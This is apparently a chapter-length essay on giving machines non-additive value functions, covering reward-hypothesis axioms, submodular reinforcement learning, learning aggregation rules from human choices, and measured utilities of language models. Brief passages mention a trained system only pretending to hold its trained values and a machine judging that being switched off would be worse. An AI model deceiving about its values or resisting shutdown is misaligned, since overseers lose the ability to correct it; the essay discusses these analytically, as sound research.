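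Infinitely small differences can break ties, but any chance of an ordinary difference, however small, outweighs them. If there is some chance that the universe is finite, that possibility will largely determine what we should do, which might lead to sensible choices. But suppose we were certain that the universe had filled every region of the map except one. An act with a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing the first experience in that region would be better than saving, for certain, a billion lives that contained only familiar experiences.

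## Can a machine be given a non-additive objective?

Suppose a machine has a budget for ten items of two kinds, A and B. Each A is worth 1.00 and each B is worth 0.99. If the machine maximises the linear objective

1.00a + 0.99b,

where a and b are the numbers of each kind, it buys ten of kind A. If it maximises

1.00√a + 0.99√b,

it buys five of each, because further items of the same kind add less and less. With divisible items, the best split would be 5.05 of A and 4.95 of B.

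Now suppose the designer overestimates the value of B by 2 per cent, so the machine works with about 1.01 instead of 0.99. With the linear objective, it buys ten of kind B and none of kind A. With the square-root objective, the best split moves only to 4.95 of A and 5.05 of B, so the machine still buys five of each.

How much the error costs depends on which function is right.

| True value function | Ten of A | Ten of B | Five of each |
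|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10.00 | 9.90 | 9.95 |
| Sum of square roots | 3.16 | 3.13 | 4.45 |

Most of the loss comes from using the wrong value function rather than from misestimating how good each kind is. If value is linear, buying ten of the worse kind instead of ten of the better loses only 1 per cent, because the two are almost equally good. If value instead follows the square roots, buying ten of either kind loses about 30 per cent compared with buying a mix.

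A designer who doesn't know which function is right might choose five of each, since this loses at most half a per cent. The loss is this small only because the two kinds are so close in value. If each B were worth 0.5, the best choice under the square-root function would be eight of A and two of B, which loses 10 per cent if value is linear. Buying ten of A would lose about 11 per cent if the square-root function is right, so hedging would no longer have a clear advantage.

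### A mind without boredom

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a machine with almost all human values but no "boredom", meaning our desire not to do the same thing over and over. He claims that it would replay a single highly optimised experience until the end of time. A buyer with a linear value function behaves similarly on a much smaller scale, spending the whole budget on whichever good gives the most value for its price.

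Trying new things is useful to a machine only while it has something to learn, so a successful mind would not necessarily avoid repetition. Yudkowsky argues that most machines of this kind would explore only as much as was efficient, then keep choosing the best option they had found. Suppose a machine has 1,000 turns and ten options, and one trial is enough to learn how good an option is. It can spend ten turns trying each option once and the other 990 repeating the best.

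It's also hard to specify what should bore the machine. Yudkowsky's earlier post *In Praise of Boredom* points out that we wouldn't want to get bored with breathing. A summary that MinibearRex shared in 2013 as *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom* adds that we want to get bored with playing the same level of a video game, and that changing the shade of the pixels shouldn't make it a different game. A designer would therefore need a rule for when two experiences count as the same, which is as hard to find here as it was for copied brains.

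Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that Yudkowsky's example shows only that we can't set a part of human values to zero. Human faces are "fragile" in the same way, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face, but systems that learn from many pictures of faces hardly ever leave out the nose. Grace thinks a person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. A machine that learned values from examples would be more likely to get many things slightly wrong. Grace also points out that people's values differ, so a future controlled by a machine with slightly different values may be no worse than one controlled by other people.

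We can compare these two kinds of error by varying the power p in the value function 1.00aᵖ + 0.99bᵖ, where p = 0.5 gives the square roots and p = 1 gives the linear function.

| p | Best amount of A | Best amount of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.05 | 4.95 |
| 0.6 | 5.06 | 4.94 |
| 0.9 | 5.25 | 4.75 |
| 0.99 | 7.32 | 2.68 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |

If the right power is 0.5, a machine that learned 0.6 or even 0.9 would do almost the right thing, as Grace's reply suggests. Only a machine that ignored variety completely, or almost completely, would behave as Yudkowsky fears. But if the right power is 0.99, a tiny error is enough to remove variety altogether. The Saturation View might have this problem, because its preferred version is almost linear until there are astronomical numbers of near-duplicates.

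Grace accepts that training could also go wrong by producing a system that only pretends to have the values it was trained on. Its real values could then be almost anything, so the shape of the intended function would not help.

Yudkowsky's example also assumes that people value variety for its own sake. Someone who agrees with Thornley that a world of copies of the best life is better than a varied one would not think the machine had made a mistake.

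### Why a repeated visit earns the same reward

In *reinforcement learning*, a machine, or *agent*, learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action, and a *reward function* gives it a number. Training aims to maximise the expected sum of these numbers. The standard reward is *Markov*, meaning it depends only on the current step. An agent that gets 10 for visiting a site therefore gets 10 every time it goes back.

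If an agent's reward depends only on which site it visits, no choice of rewards can give it certain preferences. Suppose the agent has one visit left, and we want it to prefer site B if it has just visited A, and A if it has just visited B. The first preference requires a higher reward for B, and the second requires a higher reward for A. Designers often multiply later rewards by a discount factor, but this shrinks both rewards by the same factor, so the contradiction remains.

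Sometimes the current state contains all the history needed to calculate a reward. A robot rewarded for taking a banana off a shelf can't get that reward twice, because the shelf is now empty. But photographing a place or replaying an experience may leave the state unchanged, and a Markov reward function would then give the same reward for each repetition.

### What the reward hypothesis assumes

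The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which claims that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out what must be true of someone's goals for this to hold. They treat a goal as a ranking of gambles over *histories*, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. Their first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. Two of them, *completeness* and *transitivity*, together mean that we can rank all gambles from worst to best, with ties allowed. The other two concern mixtures of gambles.

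- *Independence.* If we mix two gambles with the same third gamble, at the same odds, their order doesn't change.
- *Continuity.* If a gamble lies between a better one and a worse one, some mixture of the better and worse ones is exactly as good as it.

These axioms, which also lie behind Harsanyi's theorem, let us give each history a utility u, so that better gambles have higher expected utility. They don't require the utility of a history to be a sum over its steps. But we can always define the reward for a new step as the change it makes, just as we could make the value of any life a sum of its events:

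reward for a step = u(history with the step) − u(history without it).

If a machine's reward can depend on its entire past, a second hearing of a song can earn less than the first. Bowling and colleagues consider this a trivial way to satisfy the reward hypothesis, and note that calculating such a reward generally requires a complete memory of the past.

To get a Markov reward, they add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Suppose we put the same step t at the beginning of two histories, X and Y. The difference between their utilities must then be a fixed multiple of what it was before:

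u(t, X) − u(t, Y) = γ(t) × [u(X) − u(Y)].

The multiple γ(t) may depend on the added step, but not on X or Y, and it must lie between 0 and 1. The actual axiom expresses this by comparing gambles, so it doesn't presuppose any utilities. Bowling and colleagues prove that a ranking satisfies all five axioms exactly when there is a reward r for each step such that

u(t, X) = r(t) + γ(t)u(X).

Discounted repetition violates the fifth axiom. In the earlier song example, where repeats count for 60 per cent, hearing song A once is worth 10 and hearing song B once is worth 8, a difference of 2. If we add a hearing of A before each, the values become 16 and 18, a difference of −2. So γ would have to be −1, which the axiom doesn't allow.

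They find the same violation in an example from earlier work by David Abel and colleagues. An agent must choose one of two actions in each of two states, and we are happy with any plan that uses a different action in each. No Markov reward over the original states can represent this simple preference for variety.

### The additivity axiom

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) had already divided the extra assumption into a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form, *memorylessness*, requires that we can ignore the past when comparing possible futures. Under this assumption, each step has both a reward and a positive number that multiplies everything afterwards.

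Suppose a music lesson is worth nothing in itself but doubles the value of any music heard later. This value function satisfies memorylessness, because doubling all later values doesn't change their order. A memoryless function can't represent discounted repetition, which makes A better than B before the first hearing of A but worse afterwards.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need the stronger axiom, *additivity*, to remove the multipliers and get a plain sum of rewards. The two gambles below use a fair coin, and each number gives the value of what follows.

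| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A past step, then music worth 10 | Nothing |
| Gamble 2 | The same past step, then silence | Something else worth 15 |

Under additivity, replacing the past step with any other that leads to the same state cannot change which gamble is better. If the past step is an ordinary walk, worth nothing, Gamble 2 is better, with an expected value of 7.5 against 5. If the past step is the music lesson, the music is worth 20 and Gamble 1 is better, with an expected value of 10 against 7.5. The music lesson example therefore violates additivity even though it satisfies memorylessness.

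The first four axioms and additivity all hold exactly when the utility of a history is the sum of a reward for each step. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh admit that the additivity axiom is hard to interpret. They suggest considering one of its consequences instead, which is that we can improve each part of a history separately and ignore the parts that are already fixed. This is separability again, applied to steps in time instead of people.

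### Putting the past into the state

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest adding more of the past to the state if a ranking violates these axioms. An agent's state might then be "at site A, having already visited B and D" instead of just "at site A". The reward can then be lower for a repeated visit and still depend only on the current step.

The drawback is that the number of states grows quickly. With 20 sites, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sets of visited sites, and each further site doubles this number. If the reward also depends on whether the agent has visited a site once or more than once, each site has three possibilities (never, once, or more than once), which gives about 3.5 billion combinations.

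A shorter record may be enough. In the budget example, the machine needs to record only how many items of each kind it has bought, and there are 66 possible pairs of counts from no purchases up to ten. This works because we have sorted the items into two kinds. If similarity between experiences is a matter of degree, the machine may need to keep a record of nearly everything.

Even if the reward depends on the past, the agent may not need a memory. *Submodular Reinforcement Learning* (Prajapat, Mutný et al., 2023) shows that when the starting point is fixed and nothing is random, an agent can do as well as possible by looking only at its current position and the time. It could follow a timetable, visiting A at step one and B at step two. If its movements are partly random, it may end up at B at step one, and the timetable has no instruction to go to A next.

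### Where should the square root go?

A designer might try to discourage repetition by applying a concave function, such as a square root, to the rewards. Whether this works depends on what the function applies to. The following table compares ten visits to A, each worth 1.00, with five visits to A and five to B, where each visit to B is worth 0.99.

| Square root of | Ten visits to A | Five visits to each | Better option |
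|---|---|---|---|
| Each visit's reward, then add | 10.00 | 9.97 | Ten visits to A |
| The total reward | 3.162 | 3.154 | Ten visits to A |
| The total for each site, then add | 3.16 | 4.46 | Five visits to each |

Taking the square root of each reward makes a large reward count for less relative to a small one, but a repeat visit still earns as much as the first. Taking the square root of the total affects only choices that involve risk. Only the third method favours variety, and it requires a record of what the agent has already received from each site.

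The same distinction applies to language models. Suppose a developer trains a model on two scores for each answer, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. If we add the scores, an answer that scores 9 and 1 beats an answer that scores 5 and 4, by 10 to 9. If we add their square roots, the balanced answer wins, by about 4.2 to 4. This may be a good way to stop a model from sacrificing one quality for the other. But a model that gives the same balanced answer a thousand times still gets the full reward each time, so taking square roots doesn't discount repetition.

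### Submodular rewards

Prajapat and colleagues study a large class of rewards with diminishing returns. Let F(S) be the value of a set S of visited places. The function F is *submodular* if adding a new place v to a smaller set always helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the smaller one:

F(S and v) − F(S) ≥ F(T and v) − F(T), whenever T contains all of S but not v.

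Suppose a drone can see nests 1, 2 and 3 from point P, and nests 3 and 4 from point Q. If F counts the different nests the drone has seen, going to Q adds 2 if it has been nowhere else, but only 1 if it has already been to P. A submodular F can therefore discount similar places as well as exact repeats. Prajapat and colleagues also record the time of each visit, so F can treat a second visit to P as a separate item and give it some value, or none.

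The sum of square roots is submodular, and so is the part of the Saturation View that adds value for good experiences. The part that subtracts value for bad experiences is supermodular, because each additional similar bad experience subtracts less.

Their training method, SubPO, works as follows.

1. The agent tries out its current way of acting, and the program records the places it visits.
2. For each step, the program calculates how much the new place added to the value of the places visited so far.
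3. It gives each action credit for the gains that came after it, and subtracts a baseline to make the estimates less noisy.
4. It changes the agent so that actions with more credit become more likely, then repeats the process.

The gains calculated in step 2 add up to the value of the whole route, so the method has the right objective even though each gain depends on earlier parts of the route. The program can use those earlier parts to calculate credit during training even if the agent has no memory.

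### How hard are these rewards to maximise?

If an agent can pick any items it likes, a *greedy* method, which always takes the item that adds the most value, works well. In the budget example, it first takes an A, adding 1.00, then a B, adding 0.99, then another A, adding about 0.41, and so on until it has five of each. For any submodular function that never falls when we add an item, picking a fixed number of items greedily guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible value.

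The problem becomes much harder when the agent has to travel between places. A greedy drone might fly to a rich site at the end of a valley and have no time left to reach ten others. Prajapat and colleagues prove that, under a common assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed share of the best possible value in every such problem, even when nothing is random. But when rewards are additive and the number of states is finite, an efficient algorithm can find the best plan.

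SubPO has a stronger guarantee if returns don't diminish too much. If an item always adds at least a share s of what it would be worth alone, however many others the agent already has, SubPO achieves at least that share of the best possible value. This holds for problems small enough to store a separate choice for each state. If repeats always count for 60 per cent, the guarantee is 60 per cent. If value is the square root of the number of items, and there are ten of one kind, the tenth adds only 0.16 of what the first did, so the guarantee falls to 16 per cent. If a pure repeat adds nothing, as Bramble holds, the guaranteed share is zero.

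### What happened in the experiments

These results are for the worst case, and SubPO did much better in practice. Prajapat and colleagues tested it on six simulated tasks against a standard method that counts each place's full value on every visit.

| Task | What the agent should do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla nests | Fly a drone over areas with many nests | The standard method kept returning to one dense area |
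| Collecting items | Pick up a set number of each kind of fruit | SubPO did well, and slightly better with memory |
| Measuring an unknown function | Take the most informative measurements | The standard method got stuck where uncertainty was high |
| Exploring a building | Cover two rooms joined by a corridor | Without memory, SubPO covered mainly one room |
| Car racing | See as much of a track with 13 turns as possible | The standard method stayed near the start, while SubPO learned to drive |
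| Walking robot | Cover as much ground as possible | The standard method stood still, while SubPO explored |

The additive reward failed badly for the racing car because the car received a reward for the area of track it could see, so it could collect the full reward at every step without moving. But Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that other rewards, such as one for progress along the track, could also teach it to drive using standard methods. The comparison therefore shows that adding up this particular reward produces bad driving, not that every additive reward would.

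The building task shows that SubPO doesn't remove the need for memory in practice. The agent started in the middle of the corridor, with just enough time to cover both rooms. A fixed schedule of moves could have solved the task, but SubPO without memory didn't find one by trial and error. A version that could take its past route into account learned to explore both rooms.

### Rewards for whole histories

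*Global Reinforcement Learning* (De Santi, Prajapat and Krause, 2024) extends this approach to rewards that depend on a whole history in almost any way. These include *supermodular* rewards, where an item adds more when others are already present. When an agent designs a molecule, for example, an atom may be valuable only in combination with certain others. The reward can also depend on when things happen, so it could rank an improving life above a declining one.

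The method turns the problem into a series of ordinary ones. In each round, it replaces the real reward with an additive one that equals it for the current plan and never exceeds it for any other plan. Suppose the current plan is to play song A twice, for a value of 16. We could give credit of 10 for playing A first, 6 for playing it second, and 8 for playing B second. The best plan is now A followed by B, which is also worth 18 under the real reward. The guarantee on how close the method gets to the best possible plan again depends on how far the real reward departs from a sum.

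De Santi and colleagues also explain the problem with rewarding an agent for being varied on average. Some researchers use *convex reinforcement learning*, in which an agent's score depends on how often it is expected to visit each state. Suppose an agent tosses a coin at the start of the day, then plays only song A or only song B until evening. It is expected to spend half its time on each song, so it counts as perfectly varied by this measure, even though every day is monotonous. Rewarding whole histories avoids this problem because each day is scored before the scores are averaged.

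However, their method assumes that we already know how the agent's actions affect its surroundings and what reward each history should get. It can help a machine pursue a non-additive objective, but someone still has to supply the objective.

### Does it matter morally that machines can do this?

Bowling and colleagues' theorem identifies which goals a simple reward can represent, but it doesn't show which goals are reasonable. Someone who prefers song B after hearing song A can satisfy all four of the standard axioms and violate only the fifth, a violation that a designer can deal with by giving the machine a better memory. Additive rewards are easier to maximise, but that is no reason to think that value is additive.

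The experiments don't support discounting repeated goods either. A second photograph of the same nest is worth less because ecologists learn little new from it, just as a second loaf of bread adds less welfare than the first. Someone who counts every unit of information or welfare in full could use a submodular reward for the drone without changing their ethical views.

If repeated goods do count for less, though, approximately maximising the right function may be better than exactly maximising a linear one. Suppose there are 100 kinds of good, all almost equally valuable, and a machine can produce 100 items. If value is a sum of square roots, one item of each kind is worth about 100, while 100 items of the best kind are worth 10. A machine that exactly maximised the linear objective would make only the best kind and achieve a tenth of the possible value. A machine that used the right function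 and reached only the 63 per cent guaranteed by the greedy method would achieve about six times as much.

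## Can a machine learn the aggregation rule from choices?

A designer who can't decide between adding and discounting could have a machine learn the rule from other people's choices. Many systems already learn their objectives this way. People choose between two outcomes at a time, and a program fits a value function to their choices. Eckersley argues that this doesn't avoid the impossibility theorems about populations, because people's choices contain the same conflicts as their principles.

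### Four choices that no value function fits

We can see the problem with the four populations from the earlier proof.

| Population | Choice people make | Condition behind the choice |
|---|---|---|
| P: 10 lives at 100 | P over S | Quality |
| Q: 10 lives at 101 and 990 at 1 | Q over P | Dominance Addition |
| R: 1,000 lives at 2 | R over Q | Inequality Aversion |
| S: 1,000 lives at 3 | S over R | Egalitarian Dominance |

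These four choices form a cycle, so every value function is inconsistent with at least one of them, even if everyone agrees on them all.

A common method gives each outcome a score and predicts that people choose the higher-scoring of two outcomes with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the difference between the scores. If people see each pair equally often, the best fit gives all four populations the same score, so it predicts an even split on four questions that people answered unanimously. If people see the pair P and S three times as often as each other pair, the best fit gives their choice in that pair a probability of 80 per cent, but gives their choice in each of the other three pairs only 39 per cent. It therefore ranks those three pairs the wrong way round, only because people saw P and S more often.

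Eckersley gives no experiment in which people make all four choices, and someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion would choose S over P. But designers usually pool many people's choices, and the pooled choices can form a cycle even if each person is consistent. For example, if a different quarter of the group rejects each condition, three quarters still favour each of the four choices.

Eckersley argues that this matters even for today's limited systems, because a program that allocates doctors' time and laboratory tests already makes trade-offs between how long people live, their quality of life and their fertility. He also doubts that we can mix the competing objectives in fixed proportions. Suppose we add total welfare to eight billion times average welfare. The two parts are equal when there are eight billion people, but with 800 billion the first is a hundred times the second, so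 the average hardly matters.

### Leaving some comparisons open

When people can't choose between two outcomes, they may not know which is better, they may think the two are equally good, or they may be torn between objectives that they can't trade off. Eckersley points out that learning programs usually allow only for the first two. He suggests giving the machine a *partial order*, a ranking that can leave some pairs of outcomes unranked.

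A single gap is never enough to avoid a circle of this kind. His short proof uses x ≤ y to mean that y is at least as good as x.

1. Suppose that n − 1 conditions require w₁ ≤ w₂ ≤ … ≤ wₙ, and one more requires wₙ ≤ w₁. The conditions conflict because at least one of them also requires a strict improvement.
2. Suppose we leave only the last comparison open, so that neither w₁ ≤ wₙ nor wₙ ≤ w₁.
3. By transitivity, the other comparisons still give w₁ ≤ wₙ, which contradicts step 2.

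Since we can start the circle at any outcome, the same argument rules out every other single gap, so at least two conditions must fail. Two gaps are enough for the four populations. We can keep Q at least as good as P, and S better than R, and leave open how Q compares with R and how S compares with P.

### What should a machine do when it is torn?

Eckersley says the machine could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look harder for an option that is clearly better, treat the open options as equally good, or do research to break the tie. He admits that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing also has consequences, and the person may not be able to decide either.

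A machine that treats incomparable options as equally good can end up with a definitely worse outcome. Suppose 1,000 lives at welfare level 3 are incomparable both with 10 lives at level 100 and with 10 lives at level 99. A machine that plans for the 10 lives at level 100 may switch to the 1,000 lives, since it treats the two as equal, and then switch to the 10 lives at level 99 for the same reason. It can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already given up, but then it needs to keep a record of those options.

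A machine could instead assign a probability to each complete ranking. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the n conditions in a circle, so the probabilities of breaking each condition must add up to at least 1. At least one must therefore be 1/n or more, which is 25 per cent for our four populations. Eckersley reaches the same bound with a longer proof. We can also use the bound to check a learned system. If a program is 90 per cent confident in each of the four comparisons, the chances of breaking each condition add up to only 40 per cent, so its numbers can't be probabilities over rankings.

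Suppose four rankings of the populations P, Q, R and S are equally likely, and each ranking breaks a different condition. Each population then has a 25 per cent chance of being the best of the four. A machine that acts only when one option has a clear lead, and otherwise asks for help, will ask for help when it compares all four. But if it compares two at a time, one of them often leads by 75 per cent to 25. The machine could then swap P for Q, Q for R, R for S and S for P, and end up with the population it started with.

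We could prevent this by giving each theory's value function a weight and maximising the weighted average. But that average is itself a value function, so it certainly violates at least one condition.

Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful machines with uncertain objectives will be less likely to take power away from people, unless those people threaten a wide range of objectives. But a machine could be uncertain about a few comparisons between populations and still be certain that the outcome would be worse if people switched it off.

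### Should the evaluators' reactions count?

Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, think the mistake is to leave the people who write the value function out of it. Suppose we tell a machine to make everyone flourish, and it secretly kills people until only a few are left, who know nothing about the killing and all flourish. This plan scores well if the function counts only the survivors' welfare and not the horror we feel at the plan now. Aliman and Kester would instead have the function score the whole change, from starting point through action to outcome, and take account of how it affects the minds of those evaluating it.

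Aliman and Kester apply this to the Repugnant Conclusion. People today may find it repugnant to prefer ten trillion barely acceptable lives to ten billion very good ones. But people who already belonged to the larger population might find the opposite preference repugnant, since getting to the smaller population might involve a genocide. Aliman and Kester claim that Arrhenius's theorem doesn't apply to rankings that include such reactions, and cite their own earlier paper for the argument.

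Judgements made from different starting points needn't conflict, because they don't belong to a single ranking. But a machine usually acts for particular people at a particular time. If we ask those people about P, Q, R and S from their current starting point, and their reactions satisfy all four conditions, we get the same circle. The genocide example also seems to be about how we may reduce a population. Hurka's constraint against killing can explain what is wrong with genocide without changing which population is better.

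### Can choices show how people combine goods?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether preferences are the right thing for a machine to learn. They criticise the assumptions that people roughly maximise a utility function, that rational agents must maximise expected utility, and that a machine should satisfy one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many.

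Programs that learn from choices often assume that the probability of choosing an option c is proportional to

e^(β × U(c)),

where U(c) is the expected utility of c and β is how reliably the person chooses the better option. If β is 0, they choose at random. If we double every utility and halve β, the predictions stay the same, so choices alone don't separate how much someone cares from how reliably they choose. Tan and colleagues mention a worse problem, which Armstrong and Mindermann described in 2018. A person's behaviour may fit the theory that they are trying to satisfy their preferences, but it fits equally well the theory that they have the opposite preferences and are trying to frustrate them.

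Choices about repeated goods are similarly hard to interpret. Someone who plays song A and then song B may expect to enjoy A less the second time, may value a repeat less even if it is just as enjoyable, or may just be curious about B. All three explanations predict the same choice, so we would have to ask the person why they chose B.

This supports the view of Tan and colleagues that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and that a machine should try to understand those values and reasons. They would use learned rewards only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values. For other tasks, they think a machine should follow standards suited to its role, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should agree on these standards. An assistant that answers letters may never need an aggregation rule. But a standard for a hospital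 program has to settle questions such as how many small benefits can outweigh one large benefit, and the people negotiating the standard may disagree about the answer.

### Measuring what language models prefer

Language models may already have learned something like an aggregation rule from human text. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) tested 18 open-source models and 5 proprietary ones, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each question described two outcomes, A and B, and the model had to choose which "implied state of the world" it would prefer. The 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact. The researchers asked each question 20 times, ten times with the options in each order.

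They then fitted a *random-utility model*, which supposes that the utility of each outcome varies from one answer to the next. Each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a spread σₓ, and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0 and the spreads are 0.6 and 0.8, the probability is Φ(1), or about 84 per cent. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92 per cent of choices between pairs that the researchers had left out of the fit. For a program that answered at random, the figure was about 50 per cent.

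Larger models also made fewer circular choices, but this doesn't show that they avoid the conflict in Eckersley's argument. The researchers looked for circular choices among randomly drawn outcomes, so a model could be consistent about kayaks, interest rates and asteroids but still make the four choices about P, Q, R and S.

To study quantities, Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes that consisted of N units of some good, such as N lives from a particular country. For each good X, they fitted the curve

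U(N) = a ln N + b,

where a and b can differ from good to good. They then calculated exchange rates, meaning how many units of one good are worth as much as a given amount of another. They report that GPT-4o would trade about 10 lives from the United States for one from Japan, and that it ranks its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. If someone asks the model directly, it may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

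### What a logarithm implies

On a logarithmic curve, every doubling adds the same amount. If a is 1, going from 10 lives to 20 adds ln 2, or about 0.69, and so does going from 1,000 to 2,000. Each added life in the second case therefore adds, on average, a hundredth as much as each added life in the first.

Suppose a rescue service expects either a small accident, in which it will save 10 people, or a large one, in which it will save 1,000. The two are equally likely, and the service can afford one improvement.

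| Improvement | Average extra lives saved | Average gain in ln N |
|---|---|---|
| Save 20 instead of 10 in the small accident | 5 | 0.35 |
| Save 1,900 instead of 1,000 in the large accident | 450 | 0.32 |

Someone who maximises the expected logarithm chooses the first improvement, although the second saves 90 times as many people on average.

When the value of each good is logarithmic in its quantity, the exchange rate between two goods is constant if they have the same slope a (the coefficient on the logarithm), and otherwise changes with quantity. For example, if N lives from country X are worth ln N and M lives from country Y are worth 0.8 ln M + 0.92, the exchange rate changes with quantity because the slopes are 1 and 0.8.

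| Lives from X | Number from Y worth as much | Lives from Y per life from X |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 6 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 1,000 | About 1,800 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | About 32,000 | 3.2 |

The model appears to favour people from Y in the first row and people from X in the last. A single exchange rate, such as ten American lives for one Japanese life, is therefore complete only if the two slopes are equal or we also know the quantities.

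We can't learn from the curves how to combine different goods either, because each outcome contains only one. Suppose we save 10 people from each of two countries. If the value is the logarithm of the total number saved, it is ln 20, or about 3.0. If we add the logarithms for each country, it is 2 × ln 10, or about 4.6. Both rules give 3.0 for saving 20 people from a single country, if the second leaves out countries where we save nobody. To find out which rule a model follows, we would have to ask it about outcomes that include people from both countries.

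### How much can we infer from forced choices?

One reason for doubt is that the questions describe each outcome as an observation about the world. A report that rescuers saved 1,000 people suggests that at least 1,000 people were in danger, so a model might reasonably prefer the world in which rescuers saved 10. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that each model makes its own assumptions about how the world was before. A model that believes cancer already has a cure may assign little utility to the news of one. They say that this caused little distortion in practice.

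Another objection is that a person who thought the question made no sense would still have to answer A or B, and that answer might have nothing to do with what they would really do. But Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. The largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities predict more than forced choices, although saving paintings is very different from trading lives.

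Mazeika and colleagues also looked at models that give the same letter when the options are swapped. GPT-4o answered A in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It chose the money when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They conclude that the model was indifferent at $3,000 and that such answers should count as ties. Counting them as ties made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices across many models.

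A model that appears indifferent between a car and $3,000 may instead have no ranking of the two. If they were exactly equal in value, $3,100 should be better than the car, but if they were incomparable, such a small increase might make no difference. The changes tested were too large to distinguish these possibilities, so the method may record incomparable options as ties.

Exchange rates derived from fitted curves are also fragile. If two goods have the same slope a, their exchange rate is e^(g/a), where g is the gap between their utilities at equal quantities. Suppose g is 0.69 and the combined spread is 1, so a model offered one life from each of two countries chooses the same country about 75 per cent of the time. The exchange rate is then 2 if a is 1, but 10 if a is 0.3. An extreme exchange rate may therefore mean only that the model's choices barely depend on quantity.

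Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o and a smaller version of it each gave similar utilities when the language, wording, option labels or surrounding text changed, so the utilities don't appear to be random. The exchange rates could still be unreliable, since with a slope of 0.3, an error of 0.2 in a utility nearly doubles or halves the rate.

### Is the curve really logarithmic?

If a model always chose to save more lives, we could not infer the shape of the curve from its choices, because it would choose 20 over 10 and 2,000 over 1,000 every time. The fitted distances depend on how reliably a model makes each choice. A logarithmic fit may therefore show that the model's reliability depends on the ratio of the two numbers, without showing that the model values each additional life less.

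Choices between gambles could help separate these explanations. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models come closer to valuing a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, at the average utility of its outcomes. This somewhat supports treating the distances as amounts of value. A more direct test would offer a choice between saving 100 lives for certain and an even chance of saving 10 or 1,000. A model that valued lives logarithmically and maximised expected value would be indifferent, even though the gamble saves 505 lives on average.

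A logarithmic curve can also fit well when the true utility function is very different. In one experiment, Mazeika and colleagues varied the amount of healthy life a person gains from about a tenth of a year to ten years, and excluded anyone for whom the logarithmic curve's mean squared error was above 0.05. A logarithmic curve could fit well over this range even if the true utility of N years were the bounded function 4N/(N + 1).

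| Years | Bounded function | Best-fitting logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 0.32 | 0.96 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3.2 | 3.04 | 2.86 |
| 10 | 3.64 | 3.72 |
| 1,000 | 4.00 | 7.17 |

The logarithm fits the first five rows with a mean squared error of only about 0.016, so it easily passes. But the two functions differ greatly at 1,000 years, and only the logarithm implies fanaticism.

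*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) gives another, more recent reason for caution about distances. The researchers asked twelve models to choose between investments with different expected returns and risks. For models with open weights, they directly read the scores that determine each answer, and for the others they estimated the scores from repeated choices. The models' rankings were almost perfectly transitive, and the models nearly always rejected an investment that was worse in both respects. But the strength of a preference could change when the researchers moved an option within the list or added a third option that was clearly worse than one of the others.

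These choices were about money, so we can't assume the same is true of lives. If it is, measured exchange rates will be less reliable than measured rankings. In the example with a slope of 0.3, reducing the gap from 0.69 to 0.4 would leave the order of the two countries unchanged but lower the exchange rate from 10 to about 4.

### Does a good fit make the curve morally correct?

If future experiments confirm the logarithm, they will show how a model chooses, but not whether additional lives matter less. The experiments that produced the logarithmic curves also produced the ratio of ten American lives to one Japanese life. If a good fit were a reason to accept the curve as a moral truth, it would be just as much a reason to accept that ratio.

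Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have increasingly similar utilities, but they suspect that this is because developers train them on much of the same data. If so, the models' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges would be. If people respond weakly to large numbers because they find them hard to imagine, models trained on their writing may have picked up the same weakness. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may have different curves.

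Developers can also change the curves. Mazeika and colleagues used one language model to simulate the votes of American citizens, then trained a smaller model to give the same answers. The smaller model's agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73 to 91 per cent. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to adopt attitudes to financial risk that they specified, and its choices closely matched their targets. A developer could presumably train a model the same way to value lives linearly, logarithmically or up to a fixed limit. Each function would then fit the choices of the model trained on it, even though the functions can rank the same rescues differently.
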